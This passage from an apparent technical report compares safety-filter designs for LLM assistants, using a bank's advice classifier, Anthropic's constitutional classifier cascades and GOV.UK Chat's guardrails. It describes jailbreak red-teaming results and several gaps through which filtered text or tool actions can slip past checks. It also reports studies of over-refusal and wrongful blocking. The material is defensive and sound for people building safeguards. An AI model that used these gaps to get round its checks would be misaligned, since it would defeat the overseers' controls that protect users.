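The bank's custom classifier blocks 2.84% of messages and the vendor filter blocks 1.15%, so at equal prices the custom classifier should go first. This order reduces the number of checks by less than 1%, from 198,850 to 197,160 a day, because nearly all messages are legitimate and go through both checks.

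Delays vary with the kind of check. Traefik's *From Regex to GPU* (2026) gives minimum times of 30 milliseconds for one jailbreak detector and 200 milliseconds for a content safety model. Three such checks take at least 180 to 350 milliseconds in series, but only as long as the slowest check if they run in parallel. These figures come from Traefik itself, which sells a gateway that runs checks in parallel. Traefik recommends running pattern matching first, since it takes less than a millisecond, and then running the slower checks together. If one of the slower checks blocks the request, the gateway cancels the rest.

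When checks run in parallel, each request waits for the slowest one, so the checks' average times understate the delay. If two checks each take longer than 300 milliseconds on 1% of requests, and do so independently, about 2% of requests are delayed that long. ApplyGuardrail can report its processing time with each result, which is a better basis for the bank's planning than a vendor's minimum. The bank should also time the whole round trip from its own servers.

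### Who receives the text

If the bank runs its classifier on its own servers before calling the vendor, the 2,840 messages the classifier blocks never leave the bank. The other 97,160 still go to the vendor, so this order protects privacy only slightly. Masking account numbers before sending any text protects privacy more, and can be done with pattern matching. The order matters more if the bank runs the main model itself, because running the vendor's check first would then send every customer's message to a company that otherwise receives none.

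How much traffic AWS stores depends on the model. For most OpenAI models, AWS stores traffic for up to 30 days if its classifiers flag it, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS stores all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. Some large customers are temporarily exempt. According to AWS's *Data retention*, requests to these two models fail unless the customer has opted in. AWS does not currently share the stored text with Anthropic, and the rules for older Claude models have not changed. If an application started the classifier and Fable 5 together, AWS would also store the 2,840 blocked messages.

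The terms have changed quickly. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* promised that nobody reviewed customers' text and that Bedrock didn't store it. In June, InfoQ (2026) reported that using the new Claude models on Bedrock gave Anthropic access to inputs and outputs and allowed human review of flagged content. A bank that copied either version into its privacy records would now have to correct them.

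Vendors also watch for patterns of abuse across a customer's traffic, separately from blocking individual messages. Microsoft scores these patterns by how often harmful content appears and how severe it is, and treats recurring jailbreak attempts as a sign of intent. It may then sample prompts and answers for automated review, and its staff review them when necessary. Microsoft notifies the customer by email and usually allows time to fix the problem, but it can suspend access in severe or recurring cases.

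The jailbreak attempts come from the bank's customers, but they reach the vendor under the bank's account. The vendor receives all 200 daily attempts unless the custom classifier runs first, in which case the classifier stops 140 and the vendor receives 60. If the classifier does run first, the bank has to notice when one customer keeps trying, because the vendor will have little record of it.

### Starting together when the model has tools

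If the assistant only writes text, the bank can safely start the custom classifier and the model at the same time, as long as the application shows nothing until the classifier returns its result. If the model can also use tools, withholding the text isn't enough, because a tool call can do harm before the customer sees any text.

OpenAI's toolkit for building agents runs input checks alongside the model by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools when a check fires. A setting makes the model wait for the checks to finish, and OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this when starting the agent early would be too costly or risky.

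At the bank's typical speeds, the classifier's verdict arrives 540 milliseconds before the model's first word, so an ordinary test wouldn't reveal the problem. But if one check in 1,000 takes longer than the model needs to request a tool, up to 100 messages a day could lead to an action before the verdict arrives. An unnecessary balance lookup does little damage, but the bank can't take back an email or a payment.

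There is a compromise, which is to start both together but make every tool and every displayed word wait for the verdict:

```
check  = start(custom_input_check, message)
answer = start(model_call, message)

before running any tool or showing any text:
    if wait_for(check) == "block":
        cancel(answer)
        return BLOCKED_QUESTION_NOTICE
```

This usually saves the 60 milliseconds but still wastes the model calls. It works only if the bank's own code runs the tools. If the vendor's platform runs them inside the model call, the bank can't make them wait for the check, so it should run the check before calling the model.

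A check on the customer's message also runs too early to catch instructions in a document that a tool retrieves later. OpenAI advises developers to put a check next to any tool that has side effects and to require a person's approval before sensitive actions. Its input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, so if the bank's assistant handed a customer over to a second agent for payments, the checks would not run for that agent.

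### Answers that appear word by word

Most chat applications stream the answer, showing it in pieces while the model is still writing. An output check must then either run on each piece before the customer sees it, or run afterwards and perhaps withdraw text the customer has already read. AWS and Microsoft offer both options. In the second, called asynchronous mode, the filter checks the text in the background while the application displays it.

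| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Holds back one or more pieces, checks them, then sends them | Holds back a piece, checks it, then sends it |
| Asynchronous mode | Sends text at once and blocks later pieces after finding a violation | Sends text at once and stops the stream after finding a violation |
| How late the warning can be | No stated limit | Within about 1,000 characters of the violation |
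| Restrictions on asynchronous mode | No masking of personal data | Requires permission to change the filter's settings |

The Bedrock column comes from AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Microsoft recommends its default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, like the bank's. It suggests the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing, where speed matters more and the application can remove text after displaying it.

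A thousand characters is roughly 170 English words. "You should move your savings into the global fund" is nine, so a customer could read an entire recommendation before the warning arrived. Microsoft tells developers to build the removal into their own applications. Its stream includes a marker that shows how far the filter has checked, and an application could hide everything past that marker, but that would bring back the delay that the asynchronous mode is meant to avoid.

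Developers may switch modes without thinking of it as a safety decision. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for the AI SDK programming toolkit, reports that some users whose answers from Azure arrived slowly and in large chunks fixed the problem by choosing the asynchronous filter. At the bank, a developer trying to make answers appear more smoothly could remove the check that runs before customers see the text.

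If the bank enforces the advice rule with its own classifier, neither vendor's buffer helps, and the bank has to hold the answer back itself. If the model takes another four seconds to finish after its first word, and the output check takes 60 milliseconds, the customer waits about 4.7 seconds to see any text, compared with 0.6 seconds when it streams freely. Saving 60 milliseconds on the input check then shortens the wait by little more than 1%, which removes most of the reason for starting the checks and the model at the same time.

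The bank could instead release one paragraph at a time. Each check would have to cover everything written so far, because the first paragraph might describe the global fund and the second might add that it suits people in her position. If the classifier stopped the second paragraph, the first would already be on the screen, which may be acceptable if it is complete on its own.

### When the vendor's models change

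AWS periodically updates the models behind its guardrails automatically, and it recommends that customers keep testing their guardrails. Developers can save numbered versions of a guardrail, but a version presumably preserves only the customer's settings, since AWS describes no way to keep an old detection model.

A Microsoft customer may have noticed a change of this kind. In Lee's *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a developer at LG Electronics reports that the filter used to block two Korean requests as high-severity violence but now graded them low and let them through, although the team had changed no settings. One request asked for recent technology news, and the other for news about the situation in Yemen. Both look harmless, so the new grades were probably better, but the developer couldn't tell whether the filter had improved or broken and had to ask. A moderator on Microsoft's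 board treated the case as a question of filter settings and didn't confirm any change to the model.

A vendor update that improves the filter can still upset settings that the bank has tuned. Suppose the vendor updates its filter to catch more jailbreaks, but the filter then wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate messages instead of 1%. If the custom classifier is unchanged and the two make errors independently, together they would wrongly block about 3,920 legitimate messages a day, up from 2,950.

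### Shadow mode and a fixed test set

AWS calls its version of shadow mode "detect mode". The bank sets a policy's action to none, and Bedrock records what the policy detects without blocking or masking anything. In AWS's example, a violence filter set to HIGH detects violence with LOW confidence and lets the text through. Staff can read such cases and choose a weaker setting before turning on blocking.

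A developer moving between vendors could also misread the setting in that example. On Bedrock, a HIGH filter strength blocks text even when the classifier has low confidence, whereas a High threshold on Foundry blocks only the most severe text. Copying "High" from Foundry to Bedrock would therefore replace the most permissive of the ordinary settings with the strictest. Microsoft has also been more restrictive about shadow mode. An older version of its *Content filtering* required Microsoft's approval before a customer could set the harm categories to report without blocking.

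Shadow mode is most useful for changes that the bank controls. To try a stricter setting, the bank can keep the existing guardrail in place and send the same text to a second one in detect mode. If it does this through ApplyGuardrail after the customer has received her answer, the trial costs money but adds no delay. Shadow mode is less useful for automatic updates, because the vendor applies them to the filter that is already blocking messages.

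To detect changes in the filter, the bank needs a regression set, a fixed collection of texts with known correct verdicts, to run through the filter every night. Because the texts stay the same, a change in the results points to a change in the filter or its settings. The bank should compare the results text by text, because totals can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose the set has 200 violating texts, and one night the filter misses 14 that it used to catch and catches 4 that it used to miss. If the update were equally likely to help or hurt on each of those 18 texts, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 3% of the time. The bank would have good reason to think the filter had become worse on texts like these.

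The daily count of blocks is another warning sign. The vendor filter blocks about 1,150 of the bank's messages on an average day, and chance alone would move that figure by about 34 in either direction. A day with 1,300 blocks suggests either the traffic or the filter has changed. If the regression set gives the same results as before, the traffic is the more likely cause.

The set needs harmless texts as well as violations, to catch errors like one in OpenAI's documentation. A sample check in *Guardrails* is meant to stop requests for help with maths homework, but its condition is reversed, so it would let those requests through and block everything else. The condition is correct in *Guardrails and human review*. Testing the check with one message about homework and one about something else would reveal the mistake. The bank can use the same set on its custom classifier, whose embedding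 model may also change if another company hosts it.

Running the set is risky because two hundred jailbreaks and violent texts every night are the kind of recurring pattern that raises a customer's abuse score at Microsoft. The bank should agree on the tests with its vendor beforehand and run them on a separate account from the one that serves customers. On Bedrock, it can also send them through ApplyGuardrail, so that no model answers them.

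## Anthropic's classifiers: a cheap check that calls a costlier one

In the orders compared for Bedrock, nearly every message goes through both checks. A cascade avoids this by running a check that uses little compute on all traffic and a more compute-intensive check only on the cases that look suspicious. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two generations of classifiers for them, and the second is a cascade. Anthropic built both to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

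### A list of what to forbid and what to allow

The first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), begins with a constitution, a written list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. In the paper's chemical-weapons example, the list forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. It also "permits" crimes that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier isn't meant to detect them. The bank could likewise list insults and threats as permitted in the constitution for its advice classifier and leave them to the vendor filter.

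A language model without safety training then writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team removes accidental refusals, translates and rewords the examples to produce more, and adds ordinary harmless text.

Training on examples made from the permitted half of the list improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the classifiers already had ordinary harmless text to learn from. Sharma and colleagues think these examples help the classifier recognise harmless questions like the ones they used to set its thresholds. If the classifier scores such questions low, its threshold can be stricter without blocking more of them.

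The system uses two language models fine-tuned as classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole prompt. The output classifier produces a new score after each token of the answer, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer when a score passes the threshold. This works with streamed answers, but some harmful text could appear before the stop. In a test, that happened in 1.17% of 10,000 outputs from attempted jailbreaks.

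### What the first system achieved

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and the best-known results come from different ones.

Red teamers, people paid to attack a system and report its weaknesses, tested a prototype for universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a subject. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for answers to ten questions. It told them how the system was designed and which of their answers had succeeded. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the work, with an uncertainty range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine contained more than six such answers.

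The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for practical use. Such a high refusal rate should in itself make a filter hard to get past.

The later version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to less than 5%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference of only 19 conversations. Red teamers had not tried to break this version, so the drop in jailbreak success is weak evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

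The overall rise in refusals was small, but it was larger among people who asked about chemistry. Of 1,000 chemistry conversations, the model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The bank's invented figures showed the same pattern for investment questions.

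The team also measured what each layer of the prototype added, using a sample of the red teamers' prompts. With only the model's own safety training, 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced that to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped three-quarters of the attacks that the input classifier had missed, although both classifiers came from the same model and similar training data.

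Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, found one universal jailbreak against the first-generation classifiers. The 2025 paper reports no universal jailbreak, so this was presumably a later bounty.

### Judging the answer with its question

Further tests showed that some harmful answers look harmless to a classifier that isn't given the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt first, then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it, using the prompt as context.

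The bank has the same problem even when no one is attacking its system. The answer "Yes, that would suit you well" doesn't mention an investment, so an output classifier that reads only the answer has no basis for blocking it. But if the customer had asked whether to move her savings into the global fund, the answer is a personal recommendation. The bank's output check should read the question and answer together, along with any earlier messages they depend on, and should be trained on examples in the same form.

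In Anthropic's tests, red teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against a rebuilt version of the first design, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The exchange classifier's rate was about half the other's, but with so few vulnerabilities the difference could be due to chance. If the two systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time.

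The exchange classifier also took 50% more compute to run than the first design, because a larger model read the answers. Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade to reduce the compute needed.

### What a cascade costs

Let *c₁* be the cost of the cheap check, *c₂* the cost of the costlier one, and *p* the share of traffic that the cheap check sends on. Every case costs *c₁*, and a share *p* of them costs another *c₂*, so

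average cost = *c₁* + *p* × *c₂*

This is less than the cost of running the costlier check on everything whenever *p* is below 1 − *c₁*/*c₂*.

In Anthropic's first cascade, the cheap check cost about a third as much as the costlier one and sent on about 10% of traffic. If the costlier check's cost, *c₂*, is 1, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the cost of using the costlier check throughout. The cheap check accounts for about 77% of this average, so sending on less traffic could save at most about 23%. Any larger saving had to come from a cheaper first check.

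Cunningham and colleagues based a check on the main model's activations, the long lists of internal numbers it produces at every token. A linear probe scores these numbers with learned weights, as the first LionGuard did with an embedding. Because the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. The team estimates that for one of Google's open models, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

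In the final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. With *c₁* close to zero, the average compute is 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier 0.43, which agrees with the eightfold reduction the team reports.

The idea is much older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to work from 2001 on finding objects in images, where a first layer that needed little computation rejected most candidates, so only the unclear ones needed more.

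### Why the cheap check should flag too much

A cascade blocks text only if both checks flag it. The second check reads only what the first one flags, so any harmful text the first check misses gets through. Wrongly flagging harmless text at the first check only adds the computation needed to run the second. The first check therefore needs a low threshold for flagging text, even one that would block too much harmless text if the check were used alone.

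The invented results from the bank's shadow-mode test illustrate the effect when scaled up to 100,000 answers a day, of which 1,000 contain an improper recommendation. Suppose the bank's small classifier costs £0.0001 per answer, and a language model that reads the bank's written policy costs £0.002. Suppose also that, of the answers it receives, the language model flags 95% of those with an improper recommendation and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

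| Small classifier's threshold | Answers sent on | Recommendations that reach customers | Proper answers wrongly blocked | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,160 | 88 | 60 | £14.32 |
| 0.5 | 1,260 | 164 | 19 | £12.52 |
| 0.7 | 800 | 335 | 5 | £11.60 |
| 0.5, with no second check | 0 | 120 | 380 | £10.00 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the small classifier passes 2.16% of answers to the policy model, so the average cost per answer is £0.0001 + 0.0216 × £0.002, or about £0.00014. Running the policy model on every answer would cost £200 a day. The cascade also makes fewer errors of both kinds than the small classifier alone at a threshold of 0.5.

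Raising the threshold to 0.7 would save £2.72 a day and let 247 more recommendations through. Even a perfect policy model couldn't stop most of those, because they would never reach it. Requiring both of the bank's filters to flag a jailbreak meant missing some for the same reason.

Anthropic set its thresholds on this principle. In its first cascade, it tuned the check that uses less compute to flag the vast majority of examples from its own red-teaming, and the check that uses more to flag only 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

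The cheap check can look for a topic instead of a violation. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has used a fast classifier that only detects whether text is about biology, followed by a more careful check of the text that is. The bank could first check whether an answer discusses investments, which is much easier than judging whether it recommends one. If 11% of answers discussed investments, the cascade would cost about £32 a day. That is more than twice the cost at a threshold of 0.3, but probably worth it if the topic check misses fewer recommendations.

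The bank also needs a rule for when the policy model is down. If it blocked every answer the small classifier flagged at 0.3, it would withhold 1,200 proper answers a day. It would do better to use the small classifier alone during the outage, with the threshold raised to 0.5.

### The two generations compared

Cunningham and colleagues compared all four designs, setting the cost of the first at 100:

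| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the final system's cost at about 1% of the cost of running the main model, down from 23.7% for the 2025 system. The cascade, newer models and more efficient software all contributed to the drop.

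The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is only about a third when measured against the rebuilt first design, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. The 0.05% figure comes from a month in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It includes correct refusals, so the rate of wrongful refusals is lower.

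The best evidence on robustness comes from combining the results for the three newer designs, which had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in their favour less than 5% of the time. This calculation generously assumes that every query is an equal and separate attempt, although one skilled person may account for thousands. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions partway through.

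No red teamer found a universal jailbreak against the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme did find some against the earlier cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. The final system has faced far fewer attempts than the first design, so someone could still find a universal jailbreak against it.

The system's strength may come partly from combining two different kinds of check. When the probe sends a case on, the system averages the probe's score with the classifier's, with nearly equal weight. On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Pairing the probe with a classifier also let fewer attacks through than pairing the two classifiers. This fits Yang's results for mixed pairs, although here both checks were trained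 on the same kind of data.

### What a developer building on Claude receives

A bank that used Claude would get Anthropic's classifiers as its vendor filter, with fewer settings than Foundry or Bedrock offers. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists them as always on, and the developer has no threshold to adjust. Anthropic gives some users access to models without these output restrictions, after manually checking that the organisation is legitimate and handles information securely.

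When a classifier stops an answer, the service returns status 200 and a `stop_reason` of `refusal`. Foundry returns an error for a blocked prompt, so a developer who moved the bank's code from Foundry to Claude without changing it would miss these refusals, and so would any monitoring that counts only errors. In outline, the new code needs this:

```
if reply.stop_reason == "refusal":
    log("vendor refusal", reply.stop_details.category)   # may be empty
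    discard(reply.content)                # may hold part of an answer
    remove_last_message(conversation)
    return BLOCKED_NOTICE
```

The code removes the message because Anthropic warns that the refusals will continue if it stays in the conversation. As on Foundry, a refusal written by the model itself doesn't trigger this code.

In September 2025, the signal contained no reason for the refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* now describes five named categories: cyber attacks, biology, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and general harms. It warns that legitimate work can trigger most of them. None covers investment advice, so the bank still needs its own classifier.

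The category also determines whether Anthropic charges for a request that a classifier refuses before the model has written anything. Anthropic charges in the biology, competing-model and reasoning categories, where it has measured few wrongful blocks, but not in the other two. If the refusal comes partway through an answer, the developer pays for the prompt and the text written up to that point.

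### Falling back to another model

Anthropic also lets developers have some refused requests retried on another Claude model. If the developer sets `fallbacks` to `"default"`, the service sends the request to the model Anthropic recommends for that category. The developer can instead name up to three models to try in order. A less capable model may be allowed to answer a request that the first one had to decline, because Anthropic sets safeguards according to each model's capabilities. Some categories, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning, have no recommended substitute, so the refusal stands.

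In June 2026 the documentation for this feature covered only Claude Fable 5, but it now covers several other models as well. The automatic version is still in beta and works only through Anthropic's own service and one of its arrangements on Google Cloud. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the developer has to make the second request from the application.

Only a classifier's refusal triggers the fallback. If the first model is overloaded or returns a server error, the application must handle the error itself. If the substitute is overloaded, the customer gets the original refusal. After a successful fallback, the service sends later messages in the same conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour, although Anthropic doesn't guarantee this.

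A second model may therefore write some of the bank's answers. This substitute might recommend funds more readily than the first model, so the bank should specify its fallback models itself and test its advice classifier on answers from each. When an answer is streaming, the substitute may continue from text the first model has already written. The bank should then run its output check on both parts as one answer, as it would if it released an answer paragraph by paragraph.

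Anthropic advises developers to set the fallback on every request, because code that retries a failed request or calls a model from inside a tool won't inherit the setting. It also suggests recording refusals and successful fallbacks separately and monitoring the difference, which is the number of refusals the fallback didn't turn into answers.

### What a small team can copy

The constitution is the easiest part to reuse. The bank already needs a written definition of a personal recommendation. It should add a list of permitted answers that resemble one, such as explaining how bonds work, stating a fund's charges or declining to say whether a fund suits the customer. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues found they could reduce wrongful blocks by identifying the subjects a classifier wrongly blocked, adding them to the permitted list and retraining the classifier. The bank could do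 the same by reviewing a few hundred blocked answers a month.

A team that rents its main model usually can't use a probe, because the vendor doesn't release the activations. The nearest substitute is a small classifier that runs on embeddings, and the bank can place it in front of a model that reads the policy, as in the example above. The bank would have to measure whether the two complement each other as well as Anthropic's pair does.

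The cascade may not be worth building for the bank. Anthropic's costlier check runs a language model on an enormous volume of traffic, and the average prompt in the 2025 sample was about 19,000 tokens. The bank has only short answers to check, 100,000 of them, and at the price quoted for Jev, checking every one would cost about $3 a day, less than the small classifier in the example. A cascade makes sense for the bank if the second check is a slow or expensive model that is clearly more accurate, because then only about 2% of customers have to wait for it.

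The bank shouldn't expect Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate either. Very few Claude users ask about chemical weapons, while a tenth of the bank's customers ask about investments. Many of the permitted answers also differ from forbidden ones by only a few words. A more realistic guide is the 2025 classifiers' block rate of 3.4% on chemistry conversations.

A small team also cannot afford comparable evidence of robustness, since Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first programme alone. But it can afford to test the whole application instead of just the classifier. One report in that programme looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a bug in its own software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer, enough for a complete recommendation. The bank should check what appears on the customer's screen when its classifier fires, because testing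 the classifier alone would have missed this bug.

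## GOV.UK Chat: what the user is told when a filter fires

GOV.UK Chat is the British government's assistant for questions about tax, benefits, driving and other public services. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, offers it in the GOV.UK app. Its job is similar to that of the bank's assistant, since it explains official guidance but "does not attempt to provide advice", according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). GDS has published an early decision about what users should see when a check stops an answer, and a journalist has since described what she saw.

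### From question to checked answer

The first check is simple pattern matching. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), GDS's parent department, describes it in *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from October 2025. The application searches each question for anything in the format of a phone number, email address or card number. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user. It saves the question only after this check.

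A language model then judges whether the question is a jailbreak attempt and returns pass or fail, according to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*.

GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the next step, question routing. A model classifies the user's message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK guidance can answer. It then selects a response from a set predefined by GDS. If the question is ambiguous, the assistant can ask the user to clarify it. If the guidance can answer the question, the application retrieves relevant passages from GOV.UK, and the model writes an answer with links to the pages it used.

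Finally, a language model checks the answer against a numbered list of rules. According to GDS, the rules exclude things such as personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. A reply of `False | None` means the answer is acceptable, while `True | "3, 4"` means it broke rules 3 and 4. The application then converts the numbers into names.

The jailbreak check and the output check are therefore policy-reading filters, which GDS can change by editing a prompt. The transparency record lists only one language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for routing questions, writing answers and judging them. A model may repeat its mistakes when it checks its own answers, much as Yang's judges often missed the same actions.

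GDS runs Claude on Amazon Bedrock, but neither the transparency record nor the privacy notice, GDS's *GOV.UK Chat*, mentions a vendor filter, so we can't tell from the public documentation whether one also runs. We can't infer it from the hosting either, because Bedrock Guardrails checks a model call only if the developer attaches it. GOV.UK Chat is good evidence about custom checks and refusals, but not about how well two filters work together.

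### One message for every broken rule

GDS decided to add an output check in July 2024, after testers got problematic answers that it didn't think better prompts could prevent. GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024) compares three designs. A separate model call for each rule would be flexible and make it clear which rule an answer had broken, but it would be slower and more expensive. A single call covering all the rules would be quicker and cheaper, though a long prompt might confuse the model. A fine-tuned model might be more accurate but would need a large training set.

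GDS chose the single call, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, because it had tested well for accuracy and used fewer resources. The published decision contains no accuracy figures. The worry about long prompts was reasonable, since Zhang and colleagues later found that gpt-oss-safeguard did far better when it checked one rule at a time.

GDS also chose to show a general message saying that the answer had failed a check, rather than one naming the rule. The only reason it recorded was the pilot's deadline, which left little time to test and improve anything more elaborate. It acknowledged that these messages would get less design work than the rest of the service. The decision therefore doesn't show that a general message is better for users.

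The assistant has since moved to Claude, and its refusals have become more varied. In *Government launches AI chatbot*, Ruby Flanagan of the consumer organisation Which? describes asking the launched version how to reduce the inheritance tax on her estate. It first told her "I cannot give advice" or "I can't answer that". On her third attempt, it said the answer didn't meet its content guidelines because it might be unclear or misleading, or might offer professional advice. It suggested that she rephrase the question, but still refused when she did.

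The short refusals probably came from the router and the longer one from the output check, since only the longer one mentions a response. Inviting her to rephrase was unhelpful because the problem seems to have been the subject of her question. The message also gave her more than one possible reason, although the output check returns the numbers of the rules that an answer broke. By Flanagan's account, none of the refusals directed her to the government's guidance on inheritance tax.

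GDS does aim to offer such directions. GDS's *'Active listening' for chat interfaces* gives an example in which a user asks for a scout group's latest accounts. The assistant can't answer directly, so it suggests where she could find them, which is the kind of reply Flanagan needed.

### What 508 blocked jailbreaks can show

GDS ran two public pilots before the launch. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. According to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the pilots included 508 jailbreak attempts, about 2% of all questions, and the safeguards stopped every one. Lloyd (2026) made the same claim about the app pilot in *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament.

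Seeing no successes in 508 attempts puts an upper limit of about 0.6% on the success rate, at 95% confidence. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *s*)⁵⁰⁸, which falls to 5% when *s* is 0.59%. If the true rate were one in 200, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing no successes.

The attempts were probably not independent, because someone whose first jailbreak fails often tries a similar one. If the 508 attempts amounted to 50 different approaches, the upper limit would be about 5.8%. The two pilots may also have tested different systems. The 2024 design specified GPT-4o for the output check, while the app pilot used Claude Sonnet 4. About 90% of the questions came from the web pilot.

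The bigger problem is that GDS doesn't explain how it identified the attempts. If it counted only the questions that its checks blocked, then every counted attempt failed by definition, and any jailbreak that got past the checks is missing from the 508. In that case, readers can't use the 0.6% limit to estimate how many jailbreaks the checks miss.

GDS staff had some chance of finding such cases, because they reviewed 1,084 questions and answers from the web pilot. If these were a random sample and included no successful jailbreaks, the whole web pilot could still have contained up to about 66, at the same 95% confidence.

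The count of 508 attempts could also be too high. If GDS's check wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary questions, which is the rate assumed for the bank's jailbreak category, about 130 of the 508 would be harmless.

GDS has made more modest claims elsewhere. Its post *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) acknowledged that jailbreaking had happened in internal tests and remained possible. The DSIT record reports that later tests, including some by the government's AI Security Institute, found the assistant resilient overall but couldn't rule out a successful attempt.

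Many more people can now use the assistant. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users in May 2026, all of whom could opt in. According to GDS, more than 7,800 people had by then asked over 15,000 questions since a quiet release in March. If jailbreak attempts were as common as in the pilots, there would have been about 290. GDS says performance has matched the recent pilot's but gives no new count of attempts. Its July update (GDS, 2026) mentions only "thousands of people" using the assistant.

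### How people rate refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of wording a refusal, using 480 participants in the United States. Each participant read eight questions, each with a harmless or harmful motive to imagine, and rated a prepared reply to each on several seven-point scales. Four of the replies were full answers, and four were different kinds of refusal. This produced 3,840 ratings, including 480 for each kind of refusal.

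The study's reply types would look something like this if a customer asked the bank whether to move her savings into the global fund:

| Reply type | At the bank | How participants rated the type |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | "Yes, move your savings into it." | Best |
| Partial answer | General facts about funds, without saying that anything is missing | Best of the refusals |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't say, because that would be personal advice." | Between partial and flat refusals |
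| Redirection | "I can't say, but here is our guide to funds." | Between partial and flat refusals |
| Flat refusal | "I can't answer that." | Worst |

Partial answers lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did. The imagined motive made almost no difference. Whether the reply matched what participants expected mattered most.

The bank shouldn't copy the study's partial answers exactly. Zheng and colleagues made them vague and left out any statement of refusal so that they would look like compliance. A bank customer could take such an answer to be complete and see no reason not to buy the fund. GDS also uses partial answers, but it wants users to be told what has been left out. The bank should do the same, even though customers may like this less. Redirection was the closest thing in the study to an honest partial answer, and participants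 rated it lower than the vague answers.

Developers also can't use ratings to decide what a filter should block, because participants preferred full answers even when they were imagining a harmful motive. The study tested single replies about subjects such as offensive language and privacy, not professional advice or long conversations, where a customer may get the same refusal several times.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested repeated refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They assigned 599 people to five groups, each using an assistant that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. Refusals came with or without an explanation. Each person rated 18 replies, some of which were deliberately false.

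Explanations made participants more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than true ones. Refusing didn't make an assistant's other answers seem more accurate. Participants who strongly disliked uncertainty gave lower overall ratings to assistants that refused.

These refusals were due to missing or conflicting information rather than a rule, so the results may not fully apply to the bank. But they suggest that better wording can't make up for a filter that blocks too much. The bank would help customers with investment questions more by checking only the answers for advice than by explaining each refusal. GOV.UK Chat has a similar problem, since it answers only 88% of the questions within its scope.

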